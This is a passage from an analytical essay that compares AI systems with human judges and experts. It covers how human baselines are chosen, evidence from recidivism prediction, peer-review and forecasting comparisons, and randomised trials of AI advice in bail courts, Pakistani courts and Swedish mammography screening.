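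*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) applies a related technique to the New York data to study changes that need no algorithm, such as a quota requiring the strictest 90 per cent of judges to match the release rate of the most lenient 10 per cent. This matters for premise 4 because a court can compare an AI system with reformed judges as well as with current ones. D'Amour's *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) describes new statistical methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for estimating a system's performance under selective labels and tried out in a real criminal justice setting.

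*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examines what judges know that the data leave out, using the justifications that bail judges in Harris County, Texas, gave for decisions the recorded data did not explain. Some of the records contained mistakes. Others lacked a defendant's history outside the county, such as time in custody elsewhere, which one judge took into account. In the remaining cases, the judge had learned details at the hearing, or from a written account of the crime, that no field in the database captured. For example, two assaults with the same database entry could differ greatly in violence.

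These findings weaken the assumption that jailed and released defendants with similar records are alike. They also suggest that part of the judges' advantage is temporary. A county could correct its forms and get records from its neighbours, and an LLM, unlike the older scoring systems, can read the written account of the crime.

### Four standards of correctness

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha points out that anyone who wants AI to improve judging must already have some ideal of good judging (abstract in *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). Researchers usually rely on one of four standards: a rule, a later outcome, expert agreement or a legitimate procedure.

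A rule is the best standard when lawyers agree on what it requires. Posner and Saran could use one to mark GPT-5's answers without waiting for events or taking a vote. But a rule cannot show that the result it requires is just, and it fails as a standard when its meaning is unclear. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) demonstrates the second problem with ten provisions of European Union law, which nine LLMs each translated into formal logic. A program then searched for cases that the translations decided differently. The models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act forbids police to use a system that categorises people by race from biometric data, and legal commentators are split too. Eric Alston and William Lehr, in an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), list three kinds of case that existing rules cannot settle: the law did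 not anticipate the facts, even agreed facts do not clearly meet or miss the legal test, or values conflict without a common measure.

Later outcomes can show who predicts better, provided that the researcher deals with selective labels, but not what a defendant deserves or how much risk a court should accept. A poorly chosen measure can also make the comparison misleading. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, if fewer than 5 per cent of people reoffend, a program that predicts that nobody will is right more than 95 per cent of the time but useless. Researchers therefore often report how well a program ranks people by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A review of six tools for pretrial decisions found scores between 0.64 and 0.73. These scores don't determine where to draw the line between release and jail, which is a choice about values.

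Expert agreement is useful when a judgment cannot be checked against a clear rule or a later outcome. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) reports a study in which sixteen professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then compared answers without knowing their source. They preferred the AI's answer in 75 per cent of nearly 3,000 comparisons. This is strong evidence that experts value the AI's answers, but it does not prove that the answers were correct, since experts can share a mistake or respond to good presentation.

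Agreement with experts also means less when the experts disagree with one another. In *BenGER* (2026), a test based on German law, an LLM's marks differed from the human reviewers' mean mark by 10.8 points on average. The reviewers' own highest and lowest marks for the same answer were typically 23.9 points apart, so the LLM fell within the range of human opinion, but that range was wide. On legal correctness, the LLM agreed less with the reviewers about answers written by LLMs (a correlation of 0.62) than about answers written by people (0.76), so a good result on human work may not apply to LLM-written work.

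The fourth standard is legitimate procedure, under which a ruling counts as proper if an authorised and impartial decision-maker heard both sides, gave reasons and allowed an appeal. It explains why nobody would accept a court that decided by tossing a coin, even if the result happened to be right. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power*, 2026), the lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira asks whether the duty to give reasons limits how far courts can hand their work to AI. Posner doubts that an AI's stated reasons are what produced its decision. The war-crimes experiment raises the same doubt about judges, whose stated reasons omitted the factor that had influenced them most. But a judge who gives reasons can at least be questioned, overruled and held responsible for them. This standard cannot show whether people or AI systems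 make fewer errors. A court that meets it perfectly may still jail the wrong people, and a parole program that predicts reoffending better than any board would fail it if prisoners refused parole could not find out why or challenge the decision.

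## Whom to compare the AI with, and under what conditions

A standard of correctness makes it possible to score an AI system, but premise 4 of the argument from human bias also requires a score for people. That score, the human baseline, depends on which people take the test and under what conditions. In the car-accident case, GPT-5 had a perfect record and the judges scored 52 per cent. That gap is less decisive than it looks, because the judges had 50 minutes each and nobody knows how they would have done with a week and a law clerk.

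Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. Their checklist, drawn from research on measurement and on AI testing, covers how researchers design, carry out and report a baseline. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support the frequent claims that a model is "super-human".

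### Which people

An AI system can be better than most adults at a task and worse than most professionals, so a claim about "human performance" means little unless the researcher says whose. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. That sample suits a question about general human abilities but would be wrong for evaluating a parole program, because parole board members are not typical adults.

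The researcher also has to choose between the average person and the best one. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments. Its baseline comes from 24 researchers with direct experience of the problems. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt served as the human score.

Suppose experts' scores on a task follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. On average, the better of two experts scores about 66, the best of five about 72 and the best of ten about 75. An AI that scores 70 therefore beats the average expert and the better of two, but loses to the best of five.

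Some of that rise can be luck. If all the experts were equally skilled and their scores varied only by chance, the highest of ten scores would still average 75. A researcher who wants to compare the AI with the best human attempt should give the AI the same number of attempts, or choose the strongest person based on results on other tasks.

A ministry considering replacing its judges with AI needs to compare the AI with its average current judge, because defendants cannot choose the best one. Testing the claim that AI is better than any human judge requires a comparison with the best judge.

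### The same task under the same conditions

If only the AI gets useful background notes, the test partly measures the value of the notes. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of whether LLMs can predict the results of scientific experiments, addresses this by having human experts answer every question twice, the second time with the same background knowledge the models receive. It also matches each expert to questions in their own field. The experts' second-round scores may still be slightly inflated, since they have already thought about each question once.

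In *TasteVal*, people and AI systems had the same computing budget and time, and the same AI model wrote the code for both, so a researcher with good ideas did not lose to the AI merely by typing more slowly. The experts were paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. With that help, the study would have compared AI with people working with AI.

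A model's training data may also have included the test, and no rule about time or tools removes that advantage. The safest remedy is to ask about something nobody could have written down when the developer trained the model.

Equal conditions are best for finding out whether judges or the AI are more able. But the more practical question for a ministry is whether the AI would do better in a real court than judges do now, so the ministry should test both under the conditions they would actually work in. The Israeli parole judges spent about six minutes on a case. Giving them an hour in the test would make the present system look better than it is, and giving the AI tidy, complete files would do the same for the AI.

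The test under equal conditions is still worth running because it can show what causes the gap. If judges with an hour per case do as well as the program, the ministry could also close the gap by hiring more judges.

### What the report should disclose

Readers can judge a baseline only if the researchers describe it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for AI companies' reports on new models, starting with tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A company that uses a human baseline should describe the people and how it recruited them, give their scores, explain how it obtained them, and note any differences between their test and the AI's. A company with no baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another comparison. The standard covers only reporting, so a company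 could earn full credit for an honest account of a poor baseline.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, which predate it. OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 gave human scores for a test of practical virology. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was somewhat better but not whether that was cause for concern. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three.

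However, that comparison is also flawed, as Reed and colleagues point out. On the virology test, Gemini had to pick one right answer from several options, while the experts had taken a harder version in which they had to identify every right answer. OpenAI's o3 scored much higher on the easier version (59 per cent) than on the harder one (44 per cent), although the questions also differed slightly. The older model o1 also scored 59 per cent on the easier version but 35 per cent on the harder one, so only the harder version showed o3's improvement over o1.

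Those reports are now old, and companies may have improved since. Academic researchers have a similar problem. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined how computational linguists use people to assess long AI-written texts. They read 284 papers themselves and used an LLM to help analyse more than 1,800 others. Many papers left out important details, including who made the judgments.

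### The COMPAS comparisons

Two older studies of predicting reoffending reached different conclusions because they tested people under different conditions. Neither involved an LLM or a judge, so as evidence about AI they are mainly of historical interest, but they show that the choice of baseline can reverse a result.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. They recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. COMPAS was also a modest benchmark, because an equation with two inputs was nearly as accurate as the program was with 137.

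Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the test had been unusually easy for people. Participants saw only a few facts about each defendant, all of them good predictors. After each answer, they learned whether they had been right. Nearly half of the defendants had reoffended, so someone who expected reoffending to be common would have been roughly right.

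Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 new participants and varied these conditions. Some participants, chosen at random, got no feedback. The researchers also added cases in which reoffending was rarer, and longer descriptions with ten more risk factors, such as employment and drug use. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the original COMPAS cases and for the same defendants when the question was whether police would arrest them for a violent crime.

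| Outcome to predict | Share for whom it happened | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS | Always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% | 52% |
| Arrest for violent crime | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

The first row reproduces Dressel and Farid's result. In the second row, people without feedback trail the program by 29 points. Although the researchers repeatedly told them that only 11 per cent of defendants were arrested for violence, they predicted far too many arrests. Participants who saw the outcome after each answer gradually corrected this.

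Even so, COMPAS did no better than always answering "no". The gap in the second row shows that people overestimated the danger, not that COMPAS could tell which defendants were dangerous.

Lin and colleagues therefore also checked how well each side ranked people by risk. One set of cases consisted of people on probation, 9 per cent of whom later went back to prison. The half that participants given the longer descriptions rated riskiest contained 58 per cent of those who went back, compared with the 50 per cent expected in a random half. The riskiest half according to LSI-R, another scoring tool, contained 74 per cent, and the riskiest half according to the researchers' own statistical model contained 80 per cent. In a second set, where reoffending was more common, the corresponding figures were closer together, at 57, 62 and 66 per cent.

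People ranked about as well with the longer descriptions as with the short ones, so the added length did not confuse them. The statistical model outperformed people on the longer descriptions because it used the extra facts, which people did not.

Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation for people's results. Participants earned a dollar plus a bonus of up to five dollars, about $25 an hour on average, and the researchers excluded the 29 per cent who failed checks on whether they were paying attention. The bonus depended on a score for each prediction:

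score = 1 − (*Y* − *p*)²

Here *p* is the probability the participant gives, and *Y* is 1 if the defendant was arrested and 0 if not. This rule rewards honesty. Someone who believes the risk is 30 per cent can expect a score of 0.79 by saying so, but only 0.75 by saying 10 or 50 per cent. The researchers rounded their own model's predictions to the 30-point scale that participants used, so that it could not score higher just by being more precise.

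The conditions in Lin and colleagues' experiment are closer to those of a real court, where judges read long files and seldom learn what became of the people they released. But real files also contain irrelevant and misleading material, which the experiment left out, and judges have training and experience that the participants lacked.

The two studies also used different methods to measure how well people rank defendants. Dressel and Farid pooled many participants' answers about each defendant, while Lin and colleagues scored each participant separately and averaged the scores. A pooled answer is often better than a typical individual's, so pooling suits a comparison between the AI and a large panel, while scoring people separately suits a comparison with one judge.

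Some writers still use the 2018 result without these qualifications. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* mentions several commentators who cite it to argue that scoring tools are no more accurate than laypeople. The mixed results that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review include a comparison in which judges deciding alone did better than the PSA, a tool for pretrial decisions. The PSA's recommendations misclassified more people than the judges did and were needlessly harsh in imposing cash bail.

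### How many judges and how many cases

A baseline from a small group is uncertain even if the test was fair. In the car-accident experiment, 61 judges gave one answer each and 52 per cent followed the law. The usual formula for a 95 per cent interval gives

0.52 ± 1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 61) = 0.52 ± 0.125

or roughly 39 to 65 per cent. If researchers repeated the experiment many times with new groups of judges, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate. A model that was right every time would clearly be above this range, but a model that was right 60 per cent of the time would not. To narrow the margin to five points either way, the researchers would need about 380 judges.

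The interval accounts only for the uncertainty from having tested these judges and not others. All 61 judges decided versions of the same lawsuit. The rate for a different lawsuit could be well outside the interval, and testing more judges on the same lawsuit would not reveal this.

The problem is worse for AI, because repeating a test costs so little. A researcher who runs a model 100 times on each of five cases has 500 answers but still only five cases. If the model tends to give the same answer to the same case, the later runs add almost nothing. Statisticians estimate how many independent answers such a set is worth with the formula

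effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *n* is the total number of answers, *m* is the number of runs per case and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same case. With 500 answers, 100 runs per case and a correlation of 0.9, the result is 5.5. A researcher who put 500 into the formula for the interval would get a margin of error nearly ten times too small.

Perfect scores on a few cases are also weaker evidence of accuracy than they look. A model that errs in 26 per cent of cases still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting ten separate cases right. A model with the same chance of getting a hundred separate cases right would err in only about 3 per cent of cases.

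### AI and well-paid reviewers

Before publishing an article, a journal usually asks other researchers to assess the draft. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service started at Harvard that pays outside experts well to read a full draft and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. The study covers 124 drafts and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 per cent rated their review's quality as high or very high.

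*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) mentions a proposal by the journal editor Paul Bloom to compare AI with an easier opponent, the median reviewer, who is overburdened and unpaid. A journal deciding what to do next month needs that comparison. But if AI can beat the rapidPeer reviewers, it can very probably beat the median reviewer at the same task, so King and Worthington's choice makes a win more informative.

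The comparison had four steps.

1. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft under the same instructions as the human reviewers and without web search. It also wrote a second review with a purpose-written prompt and web search.
2. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, decided from the draft alone which of seven areas applied to it, such as methods, framing or sources.
3. GPT-5.5 compared the human and AI reviews overall and in each of those areas, in both orders. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.
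4. Three former journal editors each compared ten randomly chosen pairs without knowing that AI had written one review in each.

King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the area. The editors preferred it in 26 of their 30 judgments. The AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones and no invented sources.

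The design addresses several known faults of AI judges. Requiring a review to win in both orders removes the effect of position, and using another company's model makes the judge less likely to favour its own writing. The AI reviews kept their lead when King and Worthington compared reviews of similar length and when they had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. GPT-5.5 made its overall rankings without seeing the drafts, so a fluent but mistaken review might have won. In a later check with the full draft, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

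These checks cannot rule out tastes that AI models share. *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) repeats the criticism that AI systems think alike, which would lead GPT-5.5 to favour Claude regardless of order or style. The editors' verdicts are therefore the most valuable evidence, but there are few of them. If the 30 judgments were independent, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for 26 out of 30 would be about 70 to 95 per cent. But the editors judged the same ten pairs. If they had agreed completely, there would in effect be only ten judgments, and the interval would be about 56 to 97 per cent. Even then, the AI would be ahead on papers like these, though perhaps not by much.

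Li also objects that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would, and so could not assess the scientific depth of the advice. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, credits the care King and Worthington took but relays similar doubts about whether the editors were experts in each paper's subject, and adds that the sample contained little qualitative work. These objections limit the result more than they refute it, since specialists might also have preferred the AI reviews.

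Authors know their own papers best, and their verdicts on AI reviews have been mixed. Li describes one study in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. A large AI conference added an AI review to the human reviews of almost 23,000 papers, and authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones. They also said the AI's main weaknesses were poor judgment of the big picture, nitpicking and wordiness. Li concedes that authors have an interest in reviews that ask little of them.

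Prior exposure is another possible problem. Some of the drafts go back to 2019, so Claude may have learned from the published versions and could recommend improvements that already appear in them. King and Worthington tested for this, but using new drafts would avoid the problem altogether.

King and Worthington did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better papers. Researchers could test this by randomly giving authors a human or an AI review, then asking specialists to grade the revised drafts without knowing which kind each author received. The study also does not settle which papers a journal should publish. Turner thinks an accountable person should decide that, since it depends on what a field ought to read.

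### Professional forecasters and bots

When people and AI systems forecast public events, their forecasts can be checked against what happened, so nobody has to choose a judge. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has run such a contest since 2024 between AI programs, or bots, and its own professional forecasters. According to Metaculus's account of the spring 2026 round, the round had 173 bots and 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them.

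The bot team consisted of the ten bots that did best on questions other than the 99 shared ones. A team picked for its results on the shared questions would have looked better than it was, because some of the 173 bots would do well on any set of questions by luck. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the next round by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 1.25 in spring 2026 and 20 in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93 per cent of the time.

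This result does not prove that the teams are equally good, because the probability Wilson gives implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Either team could be several points better. The spring interval was narrower, with the bots between 4.9 points behind and 2.4 ahead. The bots have clearly improved since 2025, when the interval ran from 11 to 29 points behind.

The ranking also depends on whether teams or individuals are compared. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, although their team was barely ahead of the bot team. By summer, only four of the ten beat every bot. Adding weaker bots made the bot team worse, and a team of all 274 summer bots lost to the professionals by 12 points.

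This contest avoids several faults found in other comparisons. No model could have learned the answers in advance, because the events had not yet happened. Selective labels are not a problem either, because each event happens or does not happen regardless of what anyone forecast. Both sides answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set would hurt both.

The bots' results are a less clear guide to how AI models perform in general. Developers competed for $50,000 in prizes in spring, and many built elaborate systems. The maker of the winning bot says it runs several research tools at once and combines repeated forecasts. Metaculus also entered its own simpler bots, each a standard model with a news search and the same plain prompt, and none made the top ten. A ministry that bought an ordinary model should not expect it to forecast as well as the winners. Forecasts about car deliveries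 and elections also don't show how well either side would predict what one defendant will do.

AI does somewhat better in a second contest, against superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, presents results from what the institute calls the only benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees in *Not So Fast*. It cites its experience with clients, which it admits is a small sample, and the professionals' large leads on Metaculus, though those leads had shrunk to almost nothing by the two rounds of 2026.

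Good Judgment's better objection is that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting to the news. Such an AI can score well without adding any judgment of its own, as long as the market is usually right. Researchers could test for this by showing people and AI systems the same price and scoring each forecast by how much it improves on that price.

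## Whether replacing or advising people improves real decisions

A forecasting contest scores an AI system on its own. In a court, the system's output would go to a judge who may reject it, and the parties may appeal the judge's ruling. Premise 5 of the argument from human bias, that the AI's advantage holds in actual use, therefore needs its own evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool can predict better than judges without improving the decisions of the judges it advises. They conclude from research published up to 2025 that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

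### Why a better score may not carry over

Suppose a judge errs in 12 of every 100 cases and a program errs in 8. They disagree in 14 cases, with the program right in 9 and the judge right in 5, and both are wrong in 3 others. A judge who always follows the program makes 8 errors. To make fewer, the judge must pick the right side in at least 10 of the 14 disagreements, which is hard for someone who started out wrong in 9 of them. Settling each disagreement by coin toss would lead to about 10 errors.

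The cases can also change from one year or county to the next. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of nine sentencing tools whose scores for ranking people by risk ran from 0.42, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.82. Some of this spread is due to chance, since scores ran only from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. Very few studies checked whether the predicted probabilities were right, for example whether 10 per cent of the people with a predicted risk of 10 per cent reoffended. A tool can rank people well and still fail this check if crime has fallen since its developers collected their data.

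Courts correct some of their mistakes through panels, written reasons and appeals, so a fair comparison of judges with a program counts the errors that remain after these corrections. Suppose judges err in 10 of every 100 cases and appeals correct 4 of those errors, leaving 6. A program that errs in 8 would do worse if appeals corrected only 1 of its errors, leaving 7, perhaps because defendants could not tell what to challenge.

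### How judges respond to risk scores

Doleac, who argued in 2017 for letting computers judge, later studied what happens when judges receive a computer's advice. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for nonviolent offenders and recommending alternatives to jail or prison for those with low scores. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just below the cutoff for a recommendation with those just above it, who were almost equally risky. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The scores influenced judges, but fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative got one.

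Overall, judges locked up as many nonviolent offenders as before, but more of those locked up had high scores. If judges had learned something new about risk from the scores, reoffending should have fallen. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

One reason was a conflict of goals. Young people reoffend more often, so they received high scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. Following every recommendation would have raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 15 points relative to older offenders, but the actual rise was 4 points. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies may have mistaken this kind of leniency for poor prediction. In the published version (2024), they estimate that following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for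 the young.

Judges also used their discretion in ways that are harder to defend. Racial disparities did not detectably change across the state, but they grew in the courts where the scores had most influence, partly because judges there were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides stronger evidence against judges, using bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. It compares each judge with how the algorithm would have done if it released the same share of defendants, so a judge who merely preferred to release more people did not count as mistaken. Overriding the algorithm raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they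 overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than random choice would have.

The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They seemed to make better use of information it lacked, and in a survey they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also detained more low-risk people after a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, though that case was extraneous to the later decisions. Angelova and colleagues propose teaching judges which additional facts are worth considering.

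The algorithm did less well in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data from about 1,900 bail hearings, randomised by whether the judge saw the recommendation of the PSA, the pretrial tool. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30 per cent of cases without the advice and in 25 per cent with it. The advice did not make the decisions more accurate. Both the PSA alone and a large language model would have done worse than the judge.

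The two studies differ partly in how they set the threshold for detention. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did. In Wisconsin, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 37 per cent of cases, while the judge working without it imposed cash bail in 25 per cent. Most of the PSA's extra errors were needless recommendations of cash bail. A tool may therefore rank defendants reasonably well but still give poor advice because its threshold is too low.

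Advice can also change decisions without telling the judge anything new. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an algorithm's recommendation and found that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges faced less blame for a mistaken decision if the algorithm had recommended it. Stevenson and Doleac offer a similar explanation for why sentences for sex offenders in Virginia fell after the state introduced a score that authorised only longer ones. Public pressure can also make judges harsher. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election more often followed advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct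 rates hardly changed.

### When people and AI together beat the better of the two

People advised by AI may do better than people alone but worse than the AI would have done by itself. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly on decisions in which a person had the final say. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. The effect sizes below are in Hedges' g, a measure much like Cohen's d.

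| People with AI compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is informative. But the 2026 figures have weaknesses. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by the researchers, and just 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone.

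The average in the 2024 analysis also combines two very different results. Combinations scored 0.46 higher than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 lower than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and people with AI 69 per cent. At identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent and people with AI 90 per cent. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. The few bail judges who beat their algorithm fit this pattern.

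If an AI system makes better decisions than judges, using it to advise them will usually achieve only part of the improvement that replacing them would. On accuracy alone, this favours the strong form of the argument, in which AI replaces the judge. Advice is the more promising use if judges make better decisions than the AI.

Better design can help. In the 2026 analysis, results improved when people and AI did separate parts of a task, although these comparisons do not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. It can also help if the AI signals when it is likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment with several AI advisers that were each right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how closely their confidence tracked their accuracy. The closer the match, the more often the person and the AI together outperformed either alone.

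Advice has also improved real outcomes. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which an algorithm helped child protection workers decide which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 29 per cent, and the service placed fewer Black children under surveillance. Outcomes improved partly because workers examined other information more carefully after the algorithm drew their attention to it. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo) describes a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw risk scores directed more services to the children at highest risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Advice may have helped these workers more than judges because the algorithm was designed for the same purpose as their work, finding children in danger, whereas a sentencing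 judge also has to consider what an offender deserves.

### The Pakistani court experiment

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest test of generative AI in courts. (Mehmood also worked on the study of fasting judges.) The researchers and Pakistan's judiciary built JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes and cites the passages it uses. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts to three groups.

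| Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work | 56 | 212 |
| 180 | Yes | General course on technology and law | 10 | 25 |
| 182 | No | The same general course | – | – |

Access alone therefore led to little use. Targeted training also led judges to request more editing and summaries and to ask fewer open-ended legal questions, which are more likely to produce made-up answers. Even so, in about a fifth of all prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT for substantial judicial work, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasoning.

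The headline result, that courts resolved 6.3 per cent more cases, comes from comparing districts rather than the three groups, because the official case counts cover districts and not individual judges. Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in the first wave, in March 2024. This share was about 20 per cent in the median district. The estimate implies that a district with that share would resolve 1,848 more cases a year than a district with no such judges, compared with an average of about 29,200 resolved cases.

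Random assignment removes only some of the possible bias from this comparison. Judges volunteered for the courses, so a district's share also depended on how many had signed up, and a district with keen judges might have been getting faster anyway. The researchers found no sign of this in earlier years, but the size of the effect is surprising. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole gain, each of them resolved over 30 per cent more cases. Yet each sent JudgeGPT only about 200 prompts in 40 weeks, during which a typical judge decides about 1,000 cases. That is about one prompt for every five cases, so each prompt would have to save a great deal of time.

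Appeals fell by less than 1 per cent of the average, which was 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. The evidence for a fall is weak, but there was no large rise, which would have suggested that judges were rushing. Appeal rates are also an indirect measure of correctness, because a party who can't afford to appeal may accept a wrong ruling and a richer one may challenge a correct ruling. If JudgeGPT mainly helped judges clear simple cases, the appeal rate could have fallen without any ruling being better. Reversals by higher courts would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues expect to wait several years for them.

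They also had GPT-5-mini compare rulings that each judge wrote before and after the training. It rated the later ruling better in 59 per cent of comparisons for judges with targeted training and in 42 per cent for the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The trained judges' later rulings contained more AI-written text, which an AI grader may rate more highly. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the grader's choices about 71 per cent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

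Judges made every decision in the experiment, so it tested assistance, not replacement. Its main result concerns speed. If the gain in speed is real, it is a reason to give JudgeGPT even to entirely unbiased judges, so it supports the argument from human bias only indirectly.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast cancer screening offers a clearer test because the cancers it misses are usually found later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, an AI system gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. About 90 per cent of these scans went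 to a single radiologist, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

The researchers then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening result and before the next round, or within two years if there is none. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the reading workload, and the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the number of cancers found at screening.

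| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The third row is calculated from the first two. With AI support, screening found 6.4 of 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women, or 80.5 per cent. Most of the improvement comes from the 1.4 extra cancers found, because there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers. The extra cancers not matched by the fall in interval cancers, about 1.2 per 1,000 women, might have appeared at a later screening or might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would help distinguish the two.

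The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and narrowly did. The trial therefore shows that radiologists could do much less reading without missing many more cancers, and would probably find more at screening.

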